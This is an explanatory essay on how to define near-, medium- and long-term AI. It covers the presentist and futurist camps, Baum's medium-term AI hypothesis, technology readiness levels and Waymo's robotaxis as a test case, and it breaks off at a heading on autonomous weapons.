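# Near-term, medium-term and long-term AI: how to define the periods and assess the continuity between them

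## Why AI is divided into near, medium and long term

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for machines that do things people normally need intelligence to do, such as translating a text or driving a car. People who write about its effects on society often divide it by time period. Near-term AI means systems that already exist or soon will. Long-term AI means much more capable systems that may come later, up to machines that can think as well as people about anything. Medium-term AI lies between them, and hardly anyone treated it as a separate subject before 2019.

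Researchers, governments and funders use these periods when they argue about which problems deserve attention now. Someone who cares mostly about near-term AI may work on biased hiring software, while someone more concerned with the long term may work on how people could keep control of a machine smarter than they are. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed definitions of all three periods and suggested that the medium term might interest both groups.

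### Some basic terms

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules written by hand. The dominant kind is deep learning, which uses many layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when such a model makes mistakes in training, the training procedure adjusts the strength of its connections until it does better.

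A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, translate or summarise. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through many uncertain steps, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, using the web or handing tasks to other agents.

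Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are standard tests, usually a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. The scores call for some caution because Bengio and colleagues find that systems often do better on these tests than in real work.

The same report's glossary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Its opposite, narrow AI, does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Bengio and colleagues describe today's leading systems as general-purpose AI, meaning only that they can do many kinds of task. The term doesn't indicate how close these systems are to AGI, and people disagree about where the threshold lies.

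### Presentists and futurists

The names for the two camps, presentists and futurists, come from *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). Presentists favour attention to existing and near-term AI, while futurists favour attention to long-term AI that could radically transform the world. Baum offered this as a generalisation and noted that some experts favour attention to both.

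In Baum's account, the futurists came first. Some early AI researchers, among them Marvin Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good, expected machines to think at a human level before long. When that did not happen, the field entered a quiet period that researchers call an AI winter, and most of them turned to narrow systems for particular jobs. Human-level AI became slightly embarrassing to discuss. Baum cites the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote that researchers avoided the subject for fear of "losing our respectability".

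The dispute between presentists and futurists intensified in the mid-2010s. Deep learning had begun to yield working products, which gave presentists more to study and made the futurists' predictions seem less far-fetched. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which warned about machines far more intelligent than people, and several celebrities repeated its warning. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, replied in The New York Times in 2016 that the "hand-wringing" distracted people from real problems, mainly the discrimination that developers were already building into machine-learning systems. The same year, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni played down superintelligent AI because he thought it unlikely to arrive within 25 years. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that something more than 25 years away can still be worth worrying about.

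The classic futurist argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people can. The better one could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

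Futurists still emphasize that condition. If the first ultraintelligent machine is also the last one that people design, they have to work out how to control it before it is built, however far off that is. Many futurists add the ethical premise that future lives count as much as present ones, which Baum traces to a principle of equality. There could also be far more future lives than present ones, so on this view even a small chance of a machine taking over the world deserves attention now.

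The passage gives no reason to think that each improvement will be as easy to find as the one before. If improvements get harder to find, the "intelligence explosion" Good predicted could be slow. He also wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Good saw risks in such a machine, but his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

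Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known presentist reply. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on "overpopulation" on Mars. He allowed that Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years, but said nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He saw no realistic path from the software of the time to a dangerous machine, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he cited machine translation systems, which had been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

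Ng did worry about AI's effect on jobs. He repeated this worry and the Mars comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he also said there that he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one.

The translation example soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues credit the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, with significantly improving translation and eventually leading to today's most advanced models. In a way this supports Ng, who had said that new ideas would be necessary. But he was thinking in terms of centuries, and the transformer, an important new idea, arrived within two years.

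Good and Ng can both be right. Good was writing about how much is at stake, while Ng was talking about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, and a problem can be enormous even when nobody can start working on it. The Mars comparison doesn't address the separate question of whether any systems are both near enough to study and close enough to AGI to matter for it.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people focused on near-term AI and people focused on long-term AI were wrong to see their concerns as disconnected. The near-term concerns were immediate or imminent challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, while the long-term ones were less certain, such as broad superhuman capabilities. They argued that people concerned with the long term should pay attention to the short term, because today's research directions,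 policies and collaborations could significantly affect later developments. They also thought people concerned with the short term could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. The paper is a two-page comment and did not measure how either group behaved.

Much of the dispute has since moved to the labels "AI ethics", which tends to concentrate on injustice and tangible harm, and "AI safety", which tends to concentrate on risks from what AI systems may become able to do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a "distraction argument", similar to Crawford's, that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money away from people whom AI is already harming. The two sides mostly ignore each other, judging by *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, in which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classed 95.4% of 3,555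 papers as disengaged. The new labels do not match the older ones exactly, because many safety researchers work on systems that companies are selling today. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that disengagement perpetuates oversimplifications, including the idea that all safety researchers focus on the far future.

### The gap in the middle

While the two camps argued, few people wrote about the issues between them. Parson, Re and colleagues at the UCLA School of Law pointed this out in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), which sorted the commentary of the time by how immediate its concerns were. Most scholarly work was about applications that existed or soon would, and covered questions such as liability when a doctor relies on an AI's advice, racial discrimination by algorithms, and privacy. A smaller body of work was about existential risk, or threats to human survival or autonomy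 from something like superintelligence, which received far more attention in the press than from scholars. The group described a "wide gap" between the two, covering effects of intermediate size and immediacy.

Parson and colleagues thought many developments could fall in the gap between near-term and long-term concerns. AI might coordinate economic activity on a larger scale than any present company, or take over some decisions from legislatures, courts and government agencies. It might also give companies and political movements much stronger means of influencing people. None of this requires a machine with a will of its own. Parson and colleagues also named a few immediate concerns that extend into the gap because they would matter more as use of the technology spread, including autonomous weapons and the loss of livelihoods.

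Later that year, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* that academic habits explained why so few people worked on the middle. Technical AI researchers and philosophers are comfortable with speculation, and the extreme endpoints lend themselves to elegant theory. Researchers in most other disciplines disapprove of speculation and want observable data, which can only come from the present or the past. The middle is too speculative for people who want data and too messy for people who want theory.

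The suggestion that habit explains the neglect of the middle period came from the organisers of a three-day summer institute with about 80 participants. They admitted that it was "a little glib", and they did not survey researchers about their choices. It is still plausible, and if it is right, the neglect is poor evidence that the middle period is unimportant. Baum, writing in 2020, knew of no other publications that singled out medium-term AI as a topic needing dedicated attention.

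### Baum's definitions and the medium-term AI hypothesis

People had been using "near-term" and "long-term" loosely, sometimes for dates and sometimes for the power or the likelihood of a technology. Baum's 2020 paper considers six such dimensions and settles on two of them, feasibility for the near term and capability for the long term. The definitions run as follows:

- **Near-term AI** already exists, or developers are actively working on it with a clear path to building and deploying it. It needs no major research breakthrough.
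- **Long-term AI** has at least human-level general intelligence.
- **Medium-term AI** is what comes between: it has no clear path yet, and it falls short of human-level general intelligence.

Baum, writing in 2019 and 2020, warned that systems can shift from one period to another over time. In a plain-language summary, his institute, GCRI, gave deep learning as an example of an existing technique that people could readily use to develop near-term AI. Baum conceded that words like "clear" and "major" are vague, and that different purposes may call for different readings. A programmer and a policymaker could reasonably disagree about whether a given system was near-term.

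None of the definitions specifies a number of years. A machine with human-level general intelligence would count as long-term AI even if someone built it next year, and a targeting program used in a bomber for forty years would remain near-term AI.

Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the social issues that come with it matter to both presentists and futurists. This period might be early enough for presentists and late enough for futurists. If the hypothesis is false, there is instead what Baum called a "dead zone", a part of the medium term that is too unclear to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists.

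Continuity could make the hypothesis true. It is the extent to which techniques, capabilities, institutions and social issues persist or change only gradually. The medium term can interest presentists if it resembles the present, and futurists if it also shapes what follows.

Testing this on real events requires a reference date, because what counts as near-term depends on the date. May 2020, when Baum's paper appeared, is the obvious choice, and December 2026 allows a second look after six and a half years of developments. The next step is to set two boundaries, one around AI that had a clear path at the reference date and the other at human-level general intelligence. There must be some new forms of AI between them, which requires deciding how different a system must be to count as new. One can then measure how much carried over from one period to the next, and only then judge whether the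 middle period gave presentists and futurists something in common or left them with a dead zone.

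## Choosing a reference date and a way to separate the periods

A system's label can change when the reference date moves. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Few people in May 2020 would have seen a clear path to an AI that could do this, so judged from that date it is medium-term AI, provided that it falls short of human-level general intelligence. If the reference date is December 2026, the same AI is near-term because it already exists.

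As the reference date advances, near-term AI comes to include whatever developers have since built or worked out how to build, so systems mostly move into this category rather than out of it. The threshold for long-term AI does not depend on the date.

If the reference date is always the present, nobody can observe medium-term AI, because a system counts as near-term once it exists. Hypotheses about the medium term therefore can't be tested. Fixing the date at May 2020 solves this problem, because one can then compare those hypotheses with what developers built afterwards. A December 2026 date is better for deciding what to prepare for now.

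The exact reference date is a little arbitrary. Baum submitted the paper on medium-term AI in February 2020, revised it on 25 May and published it on 29 May. A few months hardly matter over several decades, but they could change the label of a system that a laboratory announced that spring.

### Baum's six dimensions

Baum lists six ways to describe how far away a system is once the reference date is fixed. In each, the medium term lies between the near term and the long term.

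| Dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The earliest range of years | The latest range of years |
| Feasibility | Already feasible | Hardest to achieve |
| Certainty | Developers clearly can build it | Most speculative |
| Capability | Least capable | Most capable |
| Impact | Mildest effects (arguably) | Most extreme effects |
| Urgency | Most urgent (arguably) | Least urgent |

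Calendar time suits anything that already runs on dates, such as a budget, and anyone can check whether a date has passed. But a date doesn't settle whether something matters. Etzioni treated it as if it did in 2016, using a one-question survey of fellows of the main American AI association. Of the 80 who answered, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity, though the survey had not asked about threats. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried about existential risk.

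A boundary based on expected dates also moves whenever the forecasts do. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey, close to the May 2020 reference date, in which researchers who had answered an earlier survey moved their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. Later surveys gave earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a median of 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The wording of the question mattered more than the year, because asking about the full automation of labour, instead of machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, changed the median by about 69 years.

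Forecasters still disagree widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that by some point in 2027 an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that an expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The panel was forecasting a broader capability, an AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person.

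Feasibility suits people who must soon decide what to build, buy or regulate, but it depends on judgement, and even excellent judges make mistakes. Dafoe and Russell give the example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This is only one case, and people rarely retell the cases where experts rightly called something impossible. Still, it shows that a technology can be close even when experts see no clear path to it.

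Certainty is close to feasibility, but it concerns what people know about a technology rather than the technology itself. Separating periods by certainty helps researchers who want a well-understood problem, but misleads when confidence is a poor guide to what will happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

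Capability is the natural dimension for futurists, who worry about what a machine could do, whenever it arrives. But it suggests a single scale from weak to strong, and real systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others. Even in the mathematical work of November 2026, human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat. A system's effect also depends on how widely it is used, so a capable system with few users can have less effect on a country than a simple program that decides millions of loan applications.

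Urgency is useful for deciding what to work on first, and it depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how soon the problem arrives. A problem that is 40 years away and needs 35 years of work leaves five years to spare, so it is more urgent than one that is ten years away and needs one year of work, which leaves nine. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) makes a version of this argument. It puts human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but argues that research should start anyway because a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change.

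### Comparing impacts

Impact is more complicated because there are several ways to add it up. Baum uses three quantities:

- A is the impact of near-term AI on near-term society.
- B is the impact of medium-term AI on medium-term society.
- C is the impact of long-term AI on long-term society.

Baum supposes that A < B < C, reasoning that AI will tend to have a greater effect on the society of the time as it becomes more capable and people use it more widely and for more important things.

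Someone who thinks that only people alive today matter morally would give B and C less weight, or none. An economist who discounts future effects would also give them less weight. As an example with invented numbers, let A be 10, B be 20 and C be 100, with the medium-term effects coming in 30 years and the long-term ones in 80. At a discount rate of 3% a year, B is worth about 8 today and C about 9, so near-term AI has the largest impact. At 1% a year, B is worth about 15 and C about 45, so the ranking matches Baum's again. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore rank the periods differently because they weigh future effects differently.

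Another option is to also count the effects of each period's AI on all later periods. The assessment then covers near-term AI's effects in three periods, medium-term AI's effects in two, and long-term AI's effects in one. This tends to raise the importance of near- and medium-term AI, and by a lot if early choices are hard to reverse.

Baum saw merit in both alternatives but kept the simple comparison of A, B and C. That comparison is adequate for describing how AI's power over society might grow, but it leaves out the lasting effects of early systems, which are a large part of Baum's own case for the medium term. This makes it a poor guide to what deserves attention now.

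Baum also considered marking the start of the long term by impact, counting any AI that reaches major intellectual milestones or has large, transformative effects. This would have included important narrow systems, such as ones that cause widespread job losses. Baum decided against it because the terms were vague and the AI of 2020 arguably qualified already. That objection is stronger in December 2026, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a major intellectual milestone.

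### Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions

A few months before Baum's paper appeared, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, complained that researchers were using the two labels for several things at once. They separated four:

- **Capabilities:** whether to focus on current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to focus on immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
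- **Certainty:** whether to focus on well-understood issues or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

"Impacts" is easy to misread because the two papers use it differently. Baum uses it for the size of the effects, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone use it for when the effects happen and call their size "extremity". Prunkl and Whittlestone have no separate dimension for feasibility or urgency.

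Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two things "near-term" could mean, and certainty and extremity as reasons people choose the work they do. All four are matters of degree. They plotted research groups on a chart with capabilities and impacts as its axes. They put the AI Now Institute, which studied the immediate effects of current systems, in the bottom left corner, and most of their own work in the upper left, which is for the medium- to long-term effects of near- to medium-term AI.

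They thought researchers had neglected that part of the chart because "long-term" made people think of advanced machines. As examples, they asked whether unjust decisions by today's algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, and whether data-hungry applications could permanently change what people expect of privacy. They did not explain how such effects would last, and "long-lasting" could mean a few decades or many centuries, a difference that would matter to a futurist who cares about the very distant future.

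### Parson's definition

Parson and colleagues, the UCLA group that had pointed out the gap in the middle in 2019, drew their boundaries around AI's role in society. Near-term AI, in their account, fits into decisions that existing people and organisations already make. A company sells it as a product, or it advises a doctor, a court or a board. Medium-term AI has a greater scale of application, with changes in scope, complexity and integration to match. They describe three ways this could happen:

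- AI does something like what a person or organisation does now, but on so large a scale that the present decision-makers lose power or their aims change fundamentally.
- AI takes over something that no single actor controls today, such as an outcome that emerges from a market, and makes it subject to deliberate control.
- AI does things that nobody does at all today, perhaps because no one could imagine them or carry them out.

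Human control defines the upper limit of medium-term AI. People still largely control its development and deployment, and it does not direct itself or have a will of its own. The group admitted that the extent of control might be ambiguous in particular cases.

Baum called this a reasonable definition for studying impacts and governance, but had two objections. Near-term AI already operated on a large scale, so there might be no clear line between the near and medium terms. And long-term AI would not necessarily escape human control, since futurists often discuss how to maintain it.

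The objection about scale is only partly fair. A recommendation program with a billion users is enormous, but it may still be one company's product doing one job for that company, and Parson and colleagues were looking for a change in who makes decisions. The objection about control is harder to answer. Parson and colleagues would classify a human-level machine that obeyed people perfectly as medium-term AI, while Baum would classify it as long-term AI. If the concern is whether people will keep control, a definition of long-term AI that excludes every controlled machine leaves out the cases in which they do.

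### Feasibility for one boundary, capability for the other

Baum defined the near term by feasibility, because presentists often appeal to it, and the long term by capability, because futurists often appeal to that. Prunkl and Whittlestone had criticised other people's definitions for mixing dimensions in this way. Baum mixed them openly, which produced two separate yes-or-no questions with four possible combinations of answers.

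| | Below human-level general intelligence | At least human-level general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear path at the reference date** | Near-term | Near-term and long-term at once |
| **No clear path at the reference date** | Medium-term | Long-term |

Three of the four cases are easy to classify. An existing program that improves a bomber's targeting is near-term because it has a clear path and is far below human level. An AI that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis was probably medium-term in May 2020. AGI was long-term on that date, and people who saw no clear path to it could classify it only as long-term.

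Both definitions apply to the remaining combination, an AI that matches people in general and that developers have already built or clearly know how to build. This overlap looked like a technicality in 2020, but people now argue about whether a real system qualifies. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called Astra "Proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not yet show robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life. Part of the difficulty is that, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI”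 is imminent*, the meaning of "AGI" has become less precise since it was a technical term.

Everyone in this dispute can agree that Astra is near-term AI as of December 2026, because it exists. If Brockman is right, it is also long-term AI. Presentists and futurists would then each have their usual reason to pay attention to it, so they would have little left to argue about in this case. There would also be no medium term if the reference date were December 2026, because that period ends when somebody builds long-term AI. With a reference date of May 2020, there would still have been a medium term of a little over six years.

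A system can change rows in the table when the reference date moves, because developers learn how to build new things. It changes columns only if people change their minds about where human level lies or about what the system can do.

### The B-52H bomber

Near-term AI could stay in use for decades. Baum gives the example of the B-52H, an American bomber from the 1960s that the Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s. Baum imagined the Air Force fitting it with the AI of 2020 and keeping that AI until the aircraft retired. The software would then be in use well beyond Etzioni's 25-year horizon.

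The plan for the aircraft has held up. The U.S. Air Force plans to fly it through 2050 and perhaps beyond, according to its *B-52 Stratofortress completes ferry flight after radar modification*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First B-52J Engine Upgrade to Begin Later This Year* (2026) reports that 76 are still in the fleet after roughly 65 years of service. They are due for new engines, digital cockpit controls and other upgrades, after which the Air Force will call them B-52Js. The first has arrived at Boeing's Texas plant for its new engines, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing To Start First B-52 Reengining Modification*.

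But an old aircraft can contain new software. The Air Force is replacing the bomber's radar, which it describes as "antiquated and failing", and it could replace a targeting program in the same way. Baum compared this with the 8-inch floppy disks in US nuclear weapon systems, which a 2016 government report had found still in use. Baum's paper came out after the Air Force had replaced the disks in June 2019, a change reported in Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. Still, military computer equipment from the 1970s had lasted for decades, and the Air Force kept the bomber's old radar until it was failing. Some AI from 2020 could plausibly last as long, though the aircraft's age alone does not prove that it will.

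The imagined targeting program belongs in the upper left corner of Prunkl and Whittlestone's chart because it uses current capabilities and has distant effects. "Near-term" describes the program correctly but is misleading about how long it will affect people.

### Whether to drop the labels

If the dimensions diverge so easily, it may seem better to drop the labels and describe each system by its capability, likely date, effects and so on. The labels can hide people's reasons for their priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that one group may study current AI because it believes in helping people alive today, and another because it thinks advanced AI is too hard to predict. New evidence about the speed of progress could change the second group's mind but should not affect the first group's moral view. Calling both groups "near-term" makes it hard to see what would persuade either of them.

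Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to specify whether they mean capabilities or impacts when they use "near-term" and "long-term", to be open about the beliefs behind their priorities, and to try to understand other people's. They do not ask anyone to stop using the words. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argues against these labels but recommends work on "mid-term" issues, meaning the possible effects of current research trends over the next 5 to 15 years. The recommendation is based on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that it is hard to predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. Mid-term issues might be a "sweet spot", close enough to foresee and early enough to influence.

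Labels work well as shorthand when the dimensions agree. For example, a system that already exists is usually also better understood than one that nobody knows how to build, so calling it near-term loses little. Labels are also hard to avoid when discussing continuity, which requires comparing an earlier period with a later one, because ratings for certainty and extremity do not identify those periods. When more precision is needed, the label should include a date and a reason, as in "near-term as of May 2020, because developers had a clear path to building it".

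## Judging which AI has a clear path to being built

A label such as "near-term as of May 2020" is useful only if people can agree on what counted as a clear path at the time. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopted Baum's definitions and suggested that the terms could be useful "if defined precisely". But the definition of near-term AI depends on three vague words. The path to building and deploying the system must be "clear", the system must not need a "major" research breakthrough, and the work must be a "straightforward" application of existing techniques.

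### Turning the definition into a test

Clearness is a matter of degree, as Baum acknowledges in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, so near-term AI blends gradually into medium-term AI as the path to building it becomes less clear. The best evidence of a clear path is a prototype that already works where people will use it. A funded project is weaker evidence because it shows only that the funders believe in the path, and they can be wrong.

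A breakthrough counts as major here if the system cannot work without it and nobody has achieved it yet, even in a laboratory. Developers can check whether a system needs one by listing everything it still cannot do and how they plan to fix each problem. If they have no method for fixing one of the problems, the system is not near-term.

A step is straightforward if engineers have already done something very similar. Mapping another city or collecting more data may be slow and expensive, but it does not require a new idea.

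This gives four questions to ask about a system at the reference date:

1. Has anyone shown a prototype doing the job in the conditions where people will use it?
2. Is anyone paying a team to finish it?
3. Do engineers know how to do the remaining steps?
4. Does any step depend on an unsolved research problem?

A system is clearly near-term if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. A project without a prototype, such as a translation program for one more pair of languages, can still qualify if it closely resembles an existing system. If the answer to the last question is yes, the system is medium-term regardless of how much money its developers have.

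The job and the conditions have to be specific. "Can AI drive a car?" has no single answer, because a car that can drive itself in a quiet suburb in dry weather may not be able to drive itself in a city in snow.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers use technology readiness levels to rate how mature a technology is. NASA used them to plan space projects, and the European Commission adapted them for its research programmes. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) applied the scale's nine levels to AI in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*.

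| Level | What developers have achieved | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Laboratory |
| 2 | Thought of a practical use | Laboratory |
| 3 | Shown by experiment that the idea can work | Laboratory |
| 4 | Made the basic parts work together | Laboratory |
| 5 | Tested the parts in realistic conditions | Simulated |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions | Simulated |
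| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in actual conditions | Real |
| 8 | Completed the system and had it certified | Real |
| 9 | Proved the system in actual use | Real |

For each technology, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked for the highest level that any company or research team had reached by 2020, because others tend to copy digital technology quickly. A panel of specialists then reviewed the ratings.

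This scale fits the definition fairly well, though Baum does not use it. A technology at level 7 or above has a prototype in the real world and is usually near-term. One at level 3 or below is little more than an idea and some experiments, so it is usually not near-term. Between those levels, whether a technology is near-term depends on what remains to be done.

The scale measures how far a technology has come, which is only an indirect guide to how much work remains. Some technologies get stuck at level 7 until their developers settle for a less ambitious product. The ratings also leave out costs, public acceptance and most regulatory delays, any of which can keep a working system off the market.

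### Why more general systems are less ready

The same technology can have very different ratings depending on how much people expect it to do. In 2020, robots that vacuum floors were at level 9, and many homes had one. Robots that handle varied household objects, for example to fold laundry, were at level 3. A single robot that could do most of the housework was at level 1.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields:

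| Technology | Narrow version | Level | General version | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Reads characters on standard forms | 9 | Deciphers ancient or badly damaged texts | 2–6 |
| Transport scheduling | Plans one kind of transport in advance | 9 | Plans several kinds together as conditions change | 3–7 |
| Negotiation software | Trades under fixed rules | 9 | Deals with people who may lie or change their goals | 1–3 |
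| Self-driving cars | Steers and brakes while the driver watches | 9 | Drives without any human attention | 1–3 |

They plotted readiness against generality and suggested how to read the curves. If readiness falls steeply as the task gets broader, the general version may need fundamental research. If it stays at a middling level across many tasks, the obstacle may be safety, usability or social expectations. This helps judge whether a major breakthrough is needed, though they warned that individual cases may need a different interpretation.

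Generality also explains why two people who accept the same evidence can disagree about whether a technology is near-term. When they discuss household robots, for example, one may be thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner and the other of a robot housekeeper.

### Driverless taxis in May 2020

Driverless taxis looked disappointing when Baum's paper appeared. In *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*, Vanian (2020) recalled that three years earlier a financial analyst had forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, a number the analyst called conservative. The New York Times had recently described the technology as "still far from ready". Starsky Robotics, which made self-driving trucks, had closed, and General Motors' self-driving subsidiary had reportedly laid off nearly 8% of its staff.

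But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was much further along. It had been carrying a few hundred selected customers around the Phoenix suburbs without safety drivers since the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). It also had plenty of money, having extended a funding round to $3 billion in May 2020 (Waymo, 2020).

A self-driving taxi confined to one well-mapped area passes the test, so it was near-term AI. A well-funded team had a working prototype in the real setting. The remaining work was mainly to make the service reliable and available to more people, and the existing rides were good evidence that the service did not depend on an unsolved research problem.

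A taxi that could go anywhere a skilled driver could go, however, belonged in the medium term, because nobody had a prototype or had shown that the methods used in Phoenix would work in every kind of weather and traffic.

The usual scale of driving automation makes the same distinction. A Level 4 car needs no driver under set conditions, such as particular streets, speeds and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. A Level 5 car has no such limits. In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put Level 4 at readiness 5 to 7 and Level 5 at 1 to 3.

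Waymo opened its driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020, a little over four months after Baum's paper came out. It reported that 5–10% of its rides that year had already been driverless (Waymo 2020).

The official ratings were slow to reflect this. *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a revised edition, described the Phoenix service as one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far, but still rated Level 4 at readiness 4 to 7, most commonly 5. The rating covered many systems, including trucks and automatic parking, whereas the 2020 method rated the best one. By that method, a taxi service open to the public should have reached readiness level 9 within its operating area. An average across systems is a poor guide to feasibility, because one working system is enough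 to show that the technology can be built.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. The company calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not represent its current cars very well.

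Waymo's robotaxi service is still expanding. In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), and in November it had 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Remote staff still help Waymo's cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the California regulator's data for July to September and counted 161,824 stops at which they assisted a car, or about one every 200 miles. Waymo's cars are therefore driverless in the sense that nobody is in the driver's seat, but not in the sense that they never need human help.

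Freeways have been harder. Waymo began offering freeway trips to California passengers in November 2025 and stopped them nationwide in May 2026 after problems at construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the trips from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

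### The boundary in December 2026

With the reference date moved to December 2026, a driverless taxi in another American city is clearly near-term. Waymo has opened in enough cities that adding another looks straightforward, even if getting permission takes a while.

Driverless freeway travel is near-term too, since passengers have already used it, but the path to a dependable service is less clear. If one set of corrections fails, the engineers might need more examples of construction zones, or their approach might be unable to handle unusual road layouts. If a serious attempt at a fix then fails too, it is more likely that the approach is the problem.

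The self-driving taxi that can go anywhere is probably still medium-term. But Martínez-Plumed and colleagues noted in 2022 that Level 5 is somewhat ill-defined, because it differs from Level 4 only in the size of the operating domain. Developers may never cross a distinct line into Level 5, and may instead keep adding cities, roads and kinds of weather until few exceptions are left. In that case, more and more of the medium-term system will become near-term without a single breakthrough.

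Other systems may have crossed the boundary completely. Today's language models may be an example, depending on whether they count as a new form of AI.

### Autonomous weapons

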